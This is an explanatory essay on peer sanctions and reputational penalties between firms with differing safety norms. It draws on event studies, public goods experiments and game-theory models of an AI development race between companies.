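# Peer sanctions and reputational penalties among organisations with different safety norms

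## What peer sanctions are, and why differing safety norms make them hard to use

Peer sanctions are penalties that organisations in the same trade impose on one another, directly or through an association, for taking too little care. They exist alongside state fines and prosecutions. American nuclear operators inspect one another's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, stockbrokers fund a body that can expel them, hospital doctors review their colleagues' work, and AI companies have begun to judge one another's safety practices.

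Peer sanctions have a long history, and Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, collects several examples. In some New England harbours, lobstermen cut the buoys from the traps of anyone who overfished. At the medieval Champagne fairs, judges appointed by the merchants expelled traders who broke their agreements. The Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean ostracised members who broke their commercial code. Even the cheats had some use for these rules, since a trader who defaulted still wanted others to pay him. Competing organisations often don't agree that a safety rule is useful. Managers at one firm may regard a precaution as the bare minimum, while managers at another think it a waste of money and see any penalty for omitting it as a rival's attempt to raise their costs.

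### The terms

A *safety norm* is the level of precaution an organisation treats as required, whether or not it is written down. For example, one restaurant may throw out cooked rice after a day, while another on the same street keeps it for three. A *peer sanction* is a punishment that an organisation, or an association of organisations, imposes on another for breaching a safety norm, as when traders on the street drop the second restaurant from their joint advertising. If they drop it because diners fell ill, or nearly did, this is an *incident sanction*, which follows an accident or near miss rather than a review of practices. *Peer review* is inspection of one organisation's safety practices by staff of others in the same trade, such as a cook from one restaurant checking another's fridges. A *reputational penalty* is what an organisation loses, beyond fines and damages, because customers,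 staff, investors or partners trust it less. For the restaurant, this includes the business it loses when diners stay away.

The definition of a peer sanction does not specify whose norm counts, which causes much of the difficulty in using one. For example, a kitchen that keeps rice for three days can breach its neighbour's norm while following its own.

### Why rivals police each other, and why they often don't

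Rivals have a stake in each other's conduct because outsiders cannot easily tell them apart. *Shared reputation* is the public's tendency to judge a whole industry by the conduct of its worst member. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) collects evidence of this from earlier research. News of contaminated spinach hurt sales of all salad products. A drug recall by one company cut the value of a portfolio of fifty rivals' shares by about 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained of having to live with "the sins of our brothers". Governments also treat firms as a group. American officials could not establish which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers a fee towards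 the clean-up.

A good name that everyone shares invites *free riding*, which means benefiting from others' precautions without taking one's own. The careless kitchen saves money on rice and still draws on the crowd that the careful kitchens attract. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a paper built on a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" public good, meaning one whose quality depends on the poorest contribution, so a single free rider can spoil the good name that the others' precautions have earned. However, Neeman, Öry and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, model firms that sell under one brand name to buyers who cannot fully distinguish them. These firms have an incentive to free-ride, but in some conditions sharing a name gives them stronger reasons to invest in quality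 than they would have alone, for instance when quality control is the main concern and the group starts with a poor reputation.

Punishment can deter free riding, but it burdens whoever carries it out. *Second-order free riding* means leaving that burden to others. Suppose ten careful restaurants on a street would each gain 3 if a careless one reformed, but whichever restaurant confronted it would lose 5 through damaged goodwill and legal risk. The ten would gain 30 in total, but the one that acted would lose more than it gained, so each waits for another to do it. An association can solve this by collecting 0.5 from each member, provided the members have agreed that the offence deserves punishment.

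Industry associations also struggle to punish firms. Membership is usually voluntary, and Lenox points out that a firm can escape punishment by leaving. He adds that antitrust law, which prohibits collusion between competitors, bars firms from collectively boycotting an outsider or raising its prices. Barnett and King likewise attribute the weakness of many industry bodies to antitrust limits on central control of members. In practice, associations mostly punish firms that choose to stay and accept the punishment.

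A scheme without entry standards can suffer from *adverse selection*, which means that it attracts mainly the members that most need its good name and least deserve it. A "clean kitchen" sticker that any restaurant can buy is worth most to a restaurant with something to hide. Lenox had in mind Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, whose early members polluted more on average than the firms outside it. Such a scheme can also lose the strictest firms. Lenox identified a group he called loners, which take care but stay out, in some cases because membership would associate them with worse performers.

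### Three reasons for a lower norm

Two organisations can differ on safety because one cares less about the harm, believes the risk is lower, or cannot afford the precaution. All three reasons can lead to the same conduct. Suppose a precaution costs 10 and prevents an accident that would do 1,000 of harm, most of it to other people. The first firm's managers count all of that harm and put the chance of the accident at 2 per cent, so they expect harm of 20 and spend the 10. The second firm's managers accept the 2 per cent but count only a quarter of the harm, because strangers bear the rest. The expected harm they count is 5, so they do not spend. The third firm's managers count all of the harm but put the chance at half a per cent, so they also arrive at 5 and do not spend. The fourth firm's managers agree with the first on both the harm and the chance, but they have only 6 and cannot buy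 the precaution.

An inspector would find the same thing at the last three firms, a missing precaution. The remedy differs in each case:

- Where managers care less about the harm, a penalty works by turning other people's losses into the firm's own. More evidence about the risk will not move them, because they accept the risk already.
- Where managers believe the risk is lower, evidence comes first: pooled incident records, shared tests, a joint inspection. A penalty may buy outward compliance, but the managers will think it unjust and have reason to hide their data. They may also be right, in which case the penalty punishes good judgement.
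- Where the firm cannot pay, a fine leaves it with still less to spend on safety. It needs time, money or technical help. If none is available, the choice is between tolerating the risk and closing the activity, and its competitors are poorly placed to make that choice fairly.

It is difficult to tell a firm that honestly disagrees about a risk from one that cares little about it, because the firm that cares little has every reason to claim that the risk is small. Its managers may even believe the claim. The Regulatory Review's *Self-Deception and Regulatory Compliance* gives self-deception a key role in explaining why large firms interpret the same regulatory signals so differently. Criminologists have argued over which kind of firm is typical. One school holds that corporations are "political citizens" who sometimes err, and that their offences therefore call for different regulation from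 other law-breaking. In *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, Pearce and Tombs (1990) criticise at length both that view and its rejection of the rival picture of the corporation as an "amoral calculator". The distinction matters a great deal to peers as well as regulators, because calculating firms can exploit patience meant for honest disagreement, and penalties aimed at those firms discourage honest dissenters from speaking up.

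### When a sanction deters

For a firm that does calculate, a sanction deters when

*p* × *S* > *G*

where *p* is the probability of detection, *S* the size of the sanction and *G* the gain from cutting corners. Take a gain of 10 and a detection probability of 0.5, so that only a sanction above 20 will do.

Suppose two firms would face the same public disclosure for the same breach. The first has customers who care about safety, so exposure would cost it 30 in lost business. Its expected loss is 15, which is more than the gain, so it takes the precaution. The second has customers who don't care, so exposure would cost it only 5. Its expected loss is 2.5, and it cuts the corner. The threat of disclosure restrains only the first firm, which needed it less because its customers already gave it a reason to be careful.

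A detection rate above one in three is enough to deter the first firm, but better inspection alone would not deter the second, which would lose only 5 even if every breach were detected. To deter it, peers would have to add a penalty of their own, worth more than 15 at the original odds of detection, or more than 5 if they caught every breach.

Different beliefs about risk also weaken incident sanctions. Such a sanction follows only if the accident happens, so each firm multiplies it by its own estimate of the accident's likelihood. To offset a gain of 10, the sanction must exceed 500 for managers who put that likelihood at 2 per cent, and 2,000 for those who put it at half a per cent. A penalty of 1,000 would restrain the worried firm but not the confident one. Peer review avoids this problem, since inspectors can find a missing precaution before an accident happens.

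Even states with full investigative powers struggle to meet the condition. According to The Regulatory Review, the odds of detection and the likely penalty are rarely high enough to ensure compliance. It cites research on the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, which found that sanctions were perhaps one-ninth of the optimum at present rates of detection. Competitors are in a weaker position than states because they cannot search offices or compel testimony.

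### Measuring what a bad name costs

Economists use *event studies* to examine whether real firms resemble the first or the second firm in the example. An event study estimates what an event cost a firm from how its share price moved relative to the market. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) applied this method to penalties announced between 2001 and 2011 by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange.

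They began by estimating how each company's shares normally moved with the market, using 260 trading days that ended two days before the announcement. For each day around the announcement they then computed the abnormal return, the part of the movement that the market does not explain:

abnormal return = *R* − (α + β*R*ₘ)

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares that day, *R*ₘ is the return on the market index, and α and β describe the shares' normal relation to the index. They added up the abnormal returns for the day before, the day itself and the day after. They then subtracted the fine and any compensation from the resulting loss and treated the remainder as the reputational penalty. If the shares of a company worth £1 billion fall by 2 per cent when the market's movement predicted a rise of 1 per cent, the abnormal return is minus 3 per cent, a loss of £30 million. If the fine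 and compensation come to £5 million, the reputational penalty is £25 million.

Britain suited the method unusually well because regulators normally published nothing until they had finished a case, the announcement generally stated the payments, and shareholders almost never sued afterwards. In the United States, the same news tends to emerge bit by bit over years. Armour and colleagues kept 40 of 341 cases. They excluded cases that concerned individuals or unlisted companies, cases where news had leaked, and cases where unclear compensation or other company news made the change in share price hard to interpret.

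The average reputational loss was 1.41 per cent of a company's market value, roughly nine times the average fine and five times the fine and compensation together. The loss was 2.31 per cent in the 26 cases where the misconduct harmed the firm's own customers or investors, but there was no detectable loss in the 14 cases where it harmed people who did not trade with the firm, as when a firm failed to guard against money laundering. Fourteen cases may be too few to reveal a small effect, but the difference between the groups held when the economists added back excluded cases, up to a total of 80. They also tested whether the reputational loss was simply profit that the firm would forgo by stopping the misconduct. Firms whose misconduct had clearly raised their profits lost no more than the others, which counts against that explanation.

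Research on other offences fits the same pattern. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied companies that had published false accounts, an offence against their own investors. Lost reputation made up two-thirds of the companies' fall in value and was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty. For pollution, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found share losses about the same size as the legal penalties, so reputation can explain little of the loss. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced that result and, with newer data, again found no significant reputational penalty on average.

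People who live near a polluting plant are rarely its customers, so they cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. When a safety failure mainly harms bystanders, the firm is therefore likely to resemble the second one in the example, and publicity alone will do little. In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues concluded that regulators should impose much larger penalties for wrongs against third parties. Peers could in principle supply part of the missing penalty if damage to their shared reputation gives them a reason to. An event study can also test for that damage by tracking rivals' share prices after one firm's failure, as in the research on drug and car recalls. But it requires publicly traded shares, and it measures what investors expect a firm to lose, which may differ from what the firm actually loses.

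### Five questions for any scheme

Whether a scheme can restrain firms that disagree with its norm depends largely on the answers to five questions:

1. Who detects a breach, and can they see practices or only accidents?
2. Who pays to punish it, in money, lost business or legal risk?
3. Can the target leave, and what does it lose by leaving?
4. Does the state stand behind the sanction, by enforcing it or by threatening something worse if the industry fails to act?
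5. What happens to honest reporting?

The answer to the last question affects whether the deterrence condition holds. Firms have most of the information about their own near misses. If a firm is penalised for reporting one, its staff learn to report less, the probability of detection falls, and the sanction has to be larger to deter as much as before.

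## Laboratory experiments: punishment among players who agree, and among players who do not

Economists study peer sanctions in the laboratory because they can know exactly what each player gains by not contributing and what each punishment costs. Their standard tool is the *public goods game*, in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. Keeping the money is called free riding. Paying in resembles taking a precaution that protects a whole industry's reputation.

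### A round of the game

The numbers here come from Reuben and Riedl (2013), in *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations*. Three players receive 20 points each. The experimenter multiplies whatever they pay into the pot by 1.5 and divides it equally, so every point in the pot returns half a point to each player:

earnings = 20 − own contribution + 0.5 × total contributions

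If all three players contribute everything, each ends with 30 points, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If Anna keeps her 20 points while the other two contribute all of theirs, she ends with 40 and they end with 20 each. Whatever the others do, a player loses half a point on every point she contributes, although the group as a whole gains half a point. A player who cares only about her own earnings in that round therefore contributes nothing.

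In the version with punishment, the players see what everyone contributed and may then pay to fine one another. Each point spent on a fine takes three points from its target. Anna gained 10 by keeping her money, so the others must fine her more than 10 to leave her worse off than if she had contributed. That requires them to spend four points in total. If they pay two each, Anna ends with 28 and they end with 18. If only one of them pays, that player ends with 16 and the other keeps 20. Leaving the punishment to someone else in this way is called second-order free riding. Nobody profits from fining Anna in that round, and the fine pays off only if she contributes in later rounds, when each of the others would earn 30 instead of 20.

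### Punishment among equals

Without fines, contributions tend to fall over successive rounds. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) attribute the decline to players who will contribute if others do, but want to contribute slightly less than the others. When enough players do this, the average falls even if few of them set out to exploit the group.

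Fines can stop the decline in contributions. In Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), players fined free riders heavily even when they had nothing material to gain, and fined them more the further they fell short of the group's standard. In a second experiment, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter moved 240 students into new groups of four after every round, so that nobody could benefit later from getting a free rider to contribute more. Even so, 84 per cent of the students paid to fine someone at least once. In the last round with fines, more than three-quarters of the students contributed at least 15 of their 20 points, whereas about three-quarters contributed 5 or less in the last round without fines.

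Over time, players will also move to a group that has fines. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 students choose before each of 30 rounds between a group where members could fine or reward each other and a group where they could not. Only about a third chose the group with sanctions at first. By the end, more than nine in ten had joined it and were contributing almost everything they had, while contributions in the other group had collapsed. The students could see what members of both groups earned, and contributors in the group with sanctions were soon better off.

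Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In some cities, players often fined people who had contributed more than they had themselves, a practice called *antisocial punishment*. When players could fine each other, average contributions ranged from 18 points out of 20 in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys found weak civic norms and little trust in the rule of law.

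In the other experiment, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Good Games* (2008), Nikiforakis let players retaliate against whoever had fined them, which is called *counter-punishment*. Players retaliated against roughly a quarter of the fines. Contributors became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and the groups ended up with less money than groups without fines.

Much antisocial punishment, in which players fine those who cooperate more, may be a form of counter-punishment. Nicklisch and Wolff (2011) gave players many potential rounds of punishment instead of one. They found no sign of antisocial punishment in the opening round, which suggests to them that in ordinary experiments it is mostly retaliation in advance. On this account, a free rider who expects a fine and will have no later chance to respond fines the likely punisher straight away. If so, a careful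 firm that criticises its rivals should expect trouble from those with most to fear from criticism.

### When players disagree about who owes what

In the experiments above, everyone had the same money and the same benefit from the pot, so an equal contribution was the obvious standard. Reuben and Riedl compared groups of three equal players with groups in which one member differed from the other two. In some groups that member started with 40 points but could still contribute no more than 20, and in others she could contribute all 40. In a further set everyone had 20 points, but for each point contributed, the pot returned 0.75 to one member and 0.5 to each of the others.

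The researchers first asked 225 students who did not play the game what each member ought to contribute. For equal groups, 59 per cent said everyone should contribute everything, but only 31 per cent said so for groups in which one member gained more from the pot. The students were then asked what would be fair if one member had already fallen short. For equal groups, 74 per cent chose equal contributions. For groups with unequal benefits, no answer came close to a majority: 29 per cent chose contributions that would leave everyone with equal earnings, 24 per cent chose contributions in proportion to benefits, 16 per cent chose equal contributions, and most of the rest fitted no simple rule. These students had no money at stake, so self-interest cannot account for all of the disagreement, and a neutral referee might not settle it.

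In the experiment, 210 other students played ten rounds in fixed groups, some with fines and some without. The averages below are points contributed per round.

| Group | Without fines | With fines | Rule that the fines enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| All members equal | 4.2 | 16.2 | Equal contributions |
| One richer member, who may contribute at most 20 | Richer 9.4, others 6.8 | Richer 15.3, others 15.7 | Equal contributions |
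| One richer member, who may contribute all 40 | Richer 9.1, others 7.5 | Richer 28.3, others 15.4 | Richer member contributes about twice as much |
| One member who benefits more | High-benefit 9.9, others 8.6 | High-benefit 14.6, others 12.2 | Members enforced different rules |

Inequality by itself did little harm to cooperation. When a richer member could contribute more, both she and the others punished as though she owed about twice as much as they did. When the rules capped her contribution at 20, both sides settled on equal contributions, even though she then earned almost twice as much as the others. Fines helped least where members benefited unequally from the pot. Players with the smaller benefit raised their average contribution by only 3.6 points when fines became available, compared with 12 points in equal groups.

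To find out which rule players had in mind, Reuben and Riedl worked backwards from the fines. They assumed that a player punishes a shortfall, which they measured as

*μ* × (punisher's contribution) − (1 − *μ*) × (target's contribution)

and searched for the value of *μ* that best fitted the fines between each pair of roles. A value of 0.5 means that the punisher expects the target to match her contribution. A value of two-thirds means that she expects the target to contribute twice as much as she does. They left out the groups that had reached full contribution in at least half of the rounds, because several rules require the same behaviour there.

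Where benefits differed, the high-benefit player punished the others with a *μ* of 0.49, so she was demanding equal contributions. The others punished her with a *μ* of 0.67, so they were demanding that she contribute twice as much as they did, which would have equalised earnings. On average, the high-benefit player contributed 11.7 points and the others 8.7. By her rule, they were 3 points short, and by their rule, she should have contributed about 17 and was nearly 6 points short. Each side kept to its own norm and breached the other's, like the two restaurants that store rice for different lengths of time.

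High-benefit players also tended to fine the others for contributing more than the equal share. A fine on someone who contributes more than the punisher is usually defined as antisocial, but Reuben and Riedl point out that it may be an attempt to enforce a norm with both an upper and a lower limit. A firm can likewise resent a rival whose extra precautions make its own look inadequate.

This evidence of a clash is thin because it comes from only six groups. Ten groups with unequal benefits played with fines, but the estimate excludes the four that reached full contribution. When Reuben and Riedl added those four back, the low-benefit players' demands moved closer to equal contributions. About 40 per cent of groups of every type got their members to contribute everything, which left them much less to argue about. So unequal players can come to follow a demanding standard, but the researchers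 could not predict which groups would.

### Feuds, and some evidence against them

Players in that experiment could not tell who had fined them and had no later stage in which to retaliate. Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening (2012), in *Normative conflicts and feuds*, allowed retaliation, and retaliation against the retaliation. They define a normative conflict as a situation with several plausible rules for how people ought to behave, and they created one by giving players different benefits from the pot. A fine was much more likely to start a feud in these groups than in groups with equal benefits (about three times as likely, according to Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair (2020), in *Covenants before the swords*). The threat of a feud kept contributions up, but the players spent so much on punishing each other that they lost the whole gain from cooperating.

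Judged by contributions alone, these groups would have looked successful. An industry could look successful in the same way if every firm met the common standard while spending heavily on complaints and countersuits. More time together may not solve this problem. Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2015) ran a long experiment in which players could keep punishing each other for as long as they wished, and according to Koch and colleagues, there was still no clear sign that the power to punish left groups richer.

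Other results are mixed. Most experiments infer disagreement from unequal benefits, but Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) measured it directly in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements*. They asked participants how much each player ought to contribute, then formed some groups whose members agreed and some whose members did not. The groups that disagreed still cooperated. However, *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment* found that fines raised contributions among players with equal money but not among players with unequal money, where Reuben and Riedl had found little difficulty. One plausible reason for the weaker result is that players had no obvious target. In Reuben and Riedl's game, the group always did best if everyone contributed everything, whereas this experiment used an "interior solution" game,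 in which the best contribution lies somewhere between nothing and everything. Safety spending is more like the interior solution game, since no firm can spend its whole budget on precautions.

Punishment is therefore riskier when players disagree about the norm, but it can still work. The risk is greatest when the target knows who imposed the sanction and can retaliate.

### Agreeing on the rule before punishing anyone

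The players in most of these experiments could not speak to each other, so a fine was often their only way to express what they thought was fair. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) challenged the common assumption that people cannot commit to an agreement without outside enforcement. Their groups shared a resource that overuse would deplete. Some groups could only talk, some could only fine, and some could do both. Groups that could only fine spent much of what they gained on the fines. Groups that talked first and chose their own system of sanctions did far better, keeping about 90 per cent of the maximum possible earnings after paying for the sanctions.

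Those players were equals, but the players in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations* (Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval, 2017) had unequal benefits. They could talk and make voluntary payments, but they could not fine each other. Almost every group agreed on a rule, and some members then systematically broke it.

Koch and colleagues studied a game in which players could talk, fine one another and feud. They distinguish two problems that are easy to confuse: players may not know which rule the others favour, or they may know and still disagree. Talk can resolve the first problem, but the second requires some form of compromise. When players could talk from the start, nearly 90 per cent of groups reached an understanding about what each member would contribute, and they almost always kept to it. Groups with such an understanding used about 95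 per cent less punishment than groups without one. However, about four in five of the agreements set a standard below full contributions, usually by letting the members who benefited least contribute less.

Some groups could talk only halfway through, after several rounds of fines. Among these, groups with a history of punishment were less likely to reach an agreement, especially if they had feuded. If an industry waits for a disaster before discussing its safety norm, the first round of recriminations may make agreement harder.

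In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players decide whether to join an organisation that would force its members to contribute everything. Those who joined then voted on whether to go ahead, and any one of them could stop it. Suppose four players have 20 points each and the pot returns 0.4 per point to everyone. If three of them bind themselves to contribute, each earns 24, which is more than the 20 they would earn if nobody contributed. The player who stays out earns 44. Although the three would gain by going ahead, players in the experiment mostly refused to set up an organisation unless it included everybody. Similarly, a safety scheme that could do good with most of an industry taking part may fail because the willing firms won't accept a rival staying out.

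Leaving the design to a vote can also fail when the players are uncooperative. Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, sorted players by how they had behaved in an earlier game, so that some groups consisted entirely of uncooperative people. With strict rules and high penalties imposed from outside, even these groups largely kept to the rules and contributed a lot. When they voted on the rules themselves, they were the least likely to choose sanctions and did not arrive at rules that worked.

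Przepiorka and Diekmann (2018), in *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement*, studied a situation in which one punisher is enough and everyone would prefer it to be somebody else. When punishing cost every player the same, each became less likely to do it as the group grew. When one player could punish at a lower cost than the rest, groups tended to leave the job to that player without discussing it. This settles who punishes, but it gives that player a large say over which norm the group enforces. Among companies, the punisher may also be a competitor of the company it punishes, and peer review in hospitals has been used against rivals.

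### How large a first penalty should be

A penalty can also change what people think a rule means. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa for twenty weeks. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to wait with them. After four weeks, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels per child for arriving more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled. When the centres dropped the fine several weeks later, parents kept arriving late.

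Parents may have been avoiding an imposition on the teacher before the fine, and buying extra childcare at a low price after it. The fine added a small monetary cost but removed some of the guilt. In the deterrence condition, adding a fine for a breach can lower *S* if shame or colleagues' disapproval was already a heavier penalty than the fine. The experiment involved small sums and private individuals, so it gives no reason to think that a large penalty would have the same effect. But it does suggest that a token fine for skipping a safety test might be worse than no fine.

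Field research on shared resources seems to support small fines like these. Players in the experiments pay into a pot, whereas users of fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems take from a shared resource, and Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* notes that whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. Her earlier *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared communities that had managed such resources for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to use *graduated sanctions*, penalties that start small and rise with repetition and severity. A farmer who took water out of turn might pay very little the first time and risk losing access if he persisted. The users themselves, or guards who answered to them, usually did the monitoring.

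Ostrom argued that penalties start mild because people willingly keep a rule as long as they believe others keep it too. The offender learns from a small fine that someone noticed, and everyone else learns that the rule still holds. A farmer who made a mistake or faced an emergency also has less to resent than he would after a ruinous penalty. The day-care fine stayed at 10 shekels however often a parent was late and led to nothing worse, so parents could treat it as the price of being late. A small first penalty is more likely to work if the offender knows that the next will be larger and that the last is exclusion.

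Among firms with different norms, starting with mild penalties also limits the damage when the punisher is wrong about the risk. But this works better with honest dissenters than with calculating firms, which can take advantage of the lightly punished first breach and stop just before the penalties become severe.

### From students to companies

Participants in Reuben and Riedl's experiment earned an average of €13.83 for an hour's work. Companies differ from them in several ways, and not all of these differences make peer sanctions less likely to succeed.

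The students spent their own money on fines, many with no prospect of a return. A manager who wants to punish a rival spends shareholders' money and has to justify it, perhaps to a lawyer concerned mainly with the risk of a lawsuit. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how readily companies will pay to punish. However, firms in a concentrated industry deal with each other for decades, which gives them more reason to punish, because a sanction that improves a rival's conduct has much longer to repay its cost than one in a ten-round game. They also have decades in which to retaliate, and they usually know who complained, so the experiments with counter-punishment resemble business more closely than those with anonymous fines.

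Detection is far easier in the laboratory, where every player saw exactly what the others had contributed, than among firms, whose safety practices are mostly hidden from rivals until an inspector visits or something goes wrong. The students could also see within a few rounds that members of the group with sanctions earned more. Firms that take extra care may wait years for a benefit, and if nothing goes wrong they may never be able to prove it exists. This weakens the incentive that brought nearly all of the students into the stricter group.

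In the game, free riding harms only the other players, all of whom can fine the free rider. The experiments therefore cannot show whether companies would pay to punish a breach that harms only bystanders, which tends to do little damage to reputation.

The players in these games disagreed only about how to share the burden, and all of them knew what a point in the pot would return. Their situation resembles that of firms with unequal stakes in an industry's reputation, such as a household brand and an obscure supplier. It differs from that of firms that disagree about whether a precaution works or how likely an accident is, because no player could answer a fine by arguing that the pot was worthless. Applying the results to that kind of dispute, for example to model a race between AI developers who hold different views of the danger, requires assumptions about beliefs that the experiments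 did not test.

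## A mathematical model of sanctions in an AI race

Several researchers have used mathematical models to study whether companies racing to build AI could restrain each other, an idea older than most of the models. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, described a collective action problem: each company might prefer to release only safe systems but fear that a less careful rival would beat it to market. One of its recommendations was that the industry commend developers who keep to high safety standards and reproach those who don't. It also listed five conditions that favour cooperation: companies trust each other to reciprocate, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose little if a rival is careless, gain little from being careless themselves, and share the damage when something goes wrong.

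OpenAI's summary did not quantify any of this, so it can't be used to calculate how strong a reproach would have to be. Han, Pereira and colleagues published a model of the race that same year, in *To regulate or not* (2019). Their model can be used for this calculation, and they added sanctions to it in later papers. They work in evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when players copy those who do well.

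### One round of the race

Two developers compete to reach a target first, and in each round each of them acts either safely or unsafely. A safe developer pays a cost *c* for its precautions and advances one step. An unsafe developer pays nothing and advances *s* steps, where *s* is greater than 1. The two split the round's market benefit *b* in proportion to their speeds. With the values that Han and colleagues usually use (*b* = 4, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5), a developer earns the following in one round:

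| Own conduct | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | −*c* + *b*/2 = 1 | −*c* + *b*/(*s* + 1) = 0.6 |
| Unsafe | *sb*/(*s* + 1) = 2.4 | *b*/2 = 2 |

A developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. Two unsafe developers even earn twice as much as two safe ones, because within a single round, safety only reduces earnings.

### The prize and the disaster

The first developer to finish wins a prize *B*, which the two share if they tie. Han and colleagues set the prize at 10,000 and the length of the race, *W*, at 100 steps. A safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish and an unsafe one needs about 67, so an unsafe developer always beats a safe one. However, a developer that is unsafe throughout has a probability *p*ᵣ of losing everything it has earned in a disaster. If it is unsafe in only half the rounds, the probability is half as large.

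The model measures success by average earnings per round. Two safe developers share the prize after 100 rounds, so each earns 50 per round from the prize and 1 from the market. An unsafe developer facing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time, so it earns 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, but it keeps these earnings only if it avoids disaster.

| Own conduct, rival's conduct | Average earnings per round | *p*ᵣ = 20% | *p*ᵣ = 60% | *p*ᵣ = 90% |
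|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | *B*/2*W* + 1 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| Safe, unsafe | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, safe | (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/*W* + 2.4) | 121.9 | 61.0 | 15.2 |
| Unsafe, unsafe | (1 − *p*ᵣ)(*sB*/2*W* + 2) | 61.6 | 30.8 | 7.7 |

When the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, two safe developers earn 51 each and two unsafe ones earn 30.8 each. But either safe developer could raise its earnings to 61 by dropping its precautions, which would leave the other with 0.6.

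Copying the other player's last move fails in this model, though it can sustain cooperation in many repeated games. A developer that starts safe and becomes unsafe in the second round then moves as fast as its unsafe rival, but it stays half a step behind and loses the whole prize.

### Three levels of risk

The prize is so much larger than the earnings in each round that it largely determines which conduct does best. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones when

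*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*

To find out how developers would behave, Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 that race in pairs. From time to time, one developer compares its earnings with another's and may copy its conduct. It does so with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*βd*)), where *d* is the other's advantage and *β* measures how strongly developers respond to success. If *β* is 0.1 and the other earns 10 more per round, the probability is 73 per cent. Safe conduct tends to spread when it earns more than unsafe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires a higher risk of disaster:

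*p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

When *s* is 1.5, these conditions divide races into three regions:

- If the risk is above 78 per cent, safety earns developers more as a group, and they choose it.
- If the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, safety still earns them more as a group, but unsafe conduct spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone.
- If the risk is below 33 per cent, unsafe conduct earns them more as a group and also spreads. They call this the innovation zone, and they regard risk-taking there as socially preferable.

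These borders apply to short races. If the target is a million steps away, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's earnings, and the chance of getting caught matters more than speed. Long races also create a dilemma, but in them developers are more cautious than is best for the group.

### Sanctions that cost speed

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) added developers that are always safe and that punish a rival for unsafe conduct in the previous round. Punishment slows the rival down, but it takes effort, so it also slows the punisher. In practice, a company might punish a rival by reporting its misconduct to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it.

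Suppose a sanction reduces the target's speed by 1 and the punisher's by 0.3. The unsafe developer's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7. The unsafe developer now needs about 198 rounds to finish and the punisher about 142, so the punisher wins the prize.

If the sanction instead slows both sides by 1, the punisher comes to a standstill and the unsafe developer still wins. But winning now takes 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 50 per round instead of 150. By Han and colleagues' condition, punishers then tend to displace unsafe developers once the risk of disaster exceeds about 60 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for safe developers that do not punish. If the sanction slows both sides by at least 1.5, neither ever finishes, and punishers have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone. In most games of cooperation, punishment works only if the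 punisher loses little relative to the harm done to the target. In a race, a sanction can work even if it slows the punisher as much as the target, because delay removes most of the unsafe developer's gain.

Second-order free riding weakens this result. When every developer is safe, those that would punish earn no more than those that wouldn't, so the number of punishers can dwindle by chance. Unsafe developers can then spread again until punishers return.

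A sanction that hurts its target a lot and the punisher little has a different drawback. With the first set of numbers, a punisher facing an even mix of punishers and unsafe developers earns about 61 per round, while an unsafe developer facing the same mix earns about 39, even with no risk of disaster. Punishers therefore tend to take over in the innovation zone too, although two unsafe developers there could earn up to 77 each. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation and found that rewards, which speed up a safe rival, do not cause it. However, rewards usually reduced unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone less than punishment did, so the researchers prefer rewards when the risk is unknown and punishment when it is clearly high.

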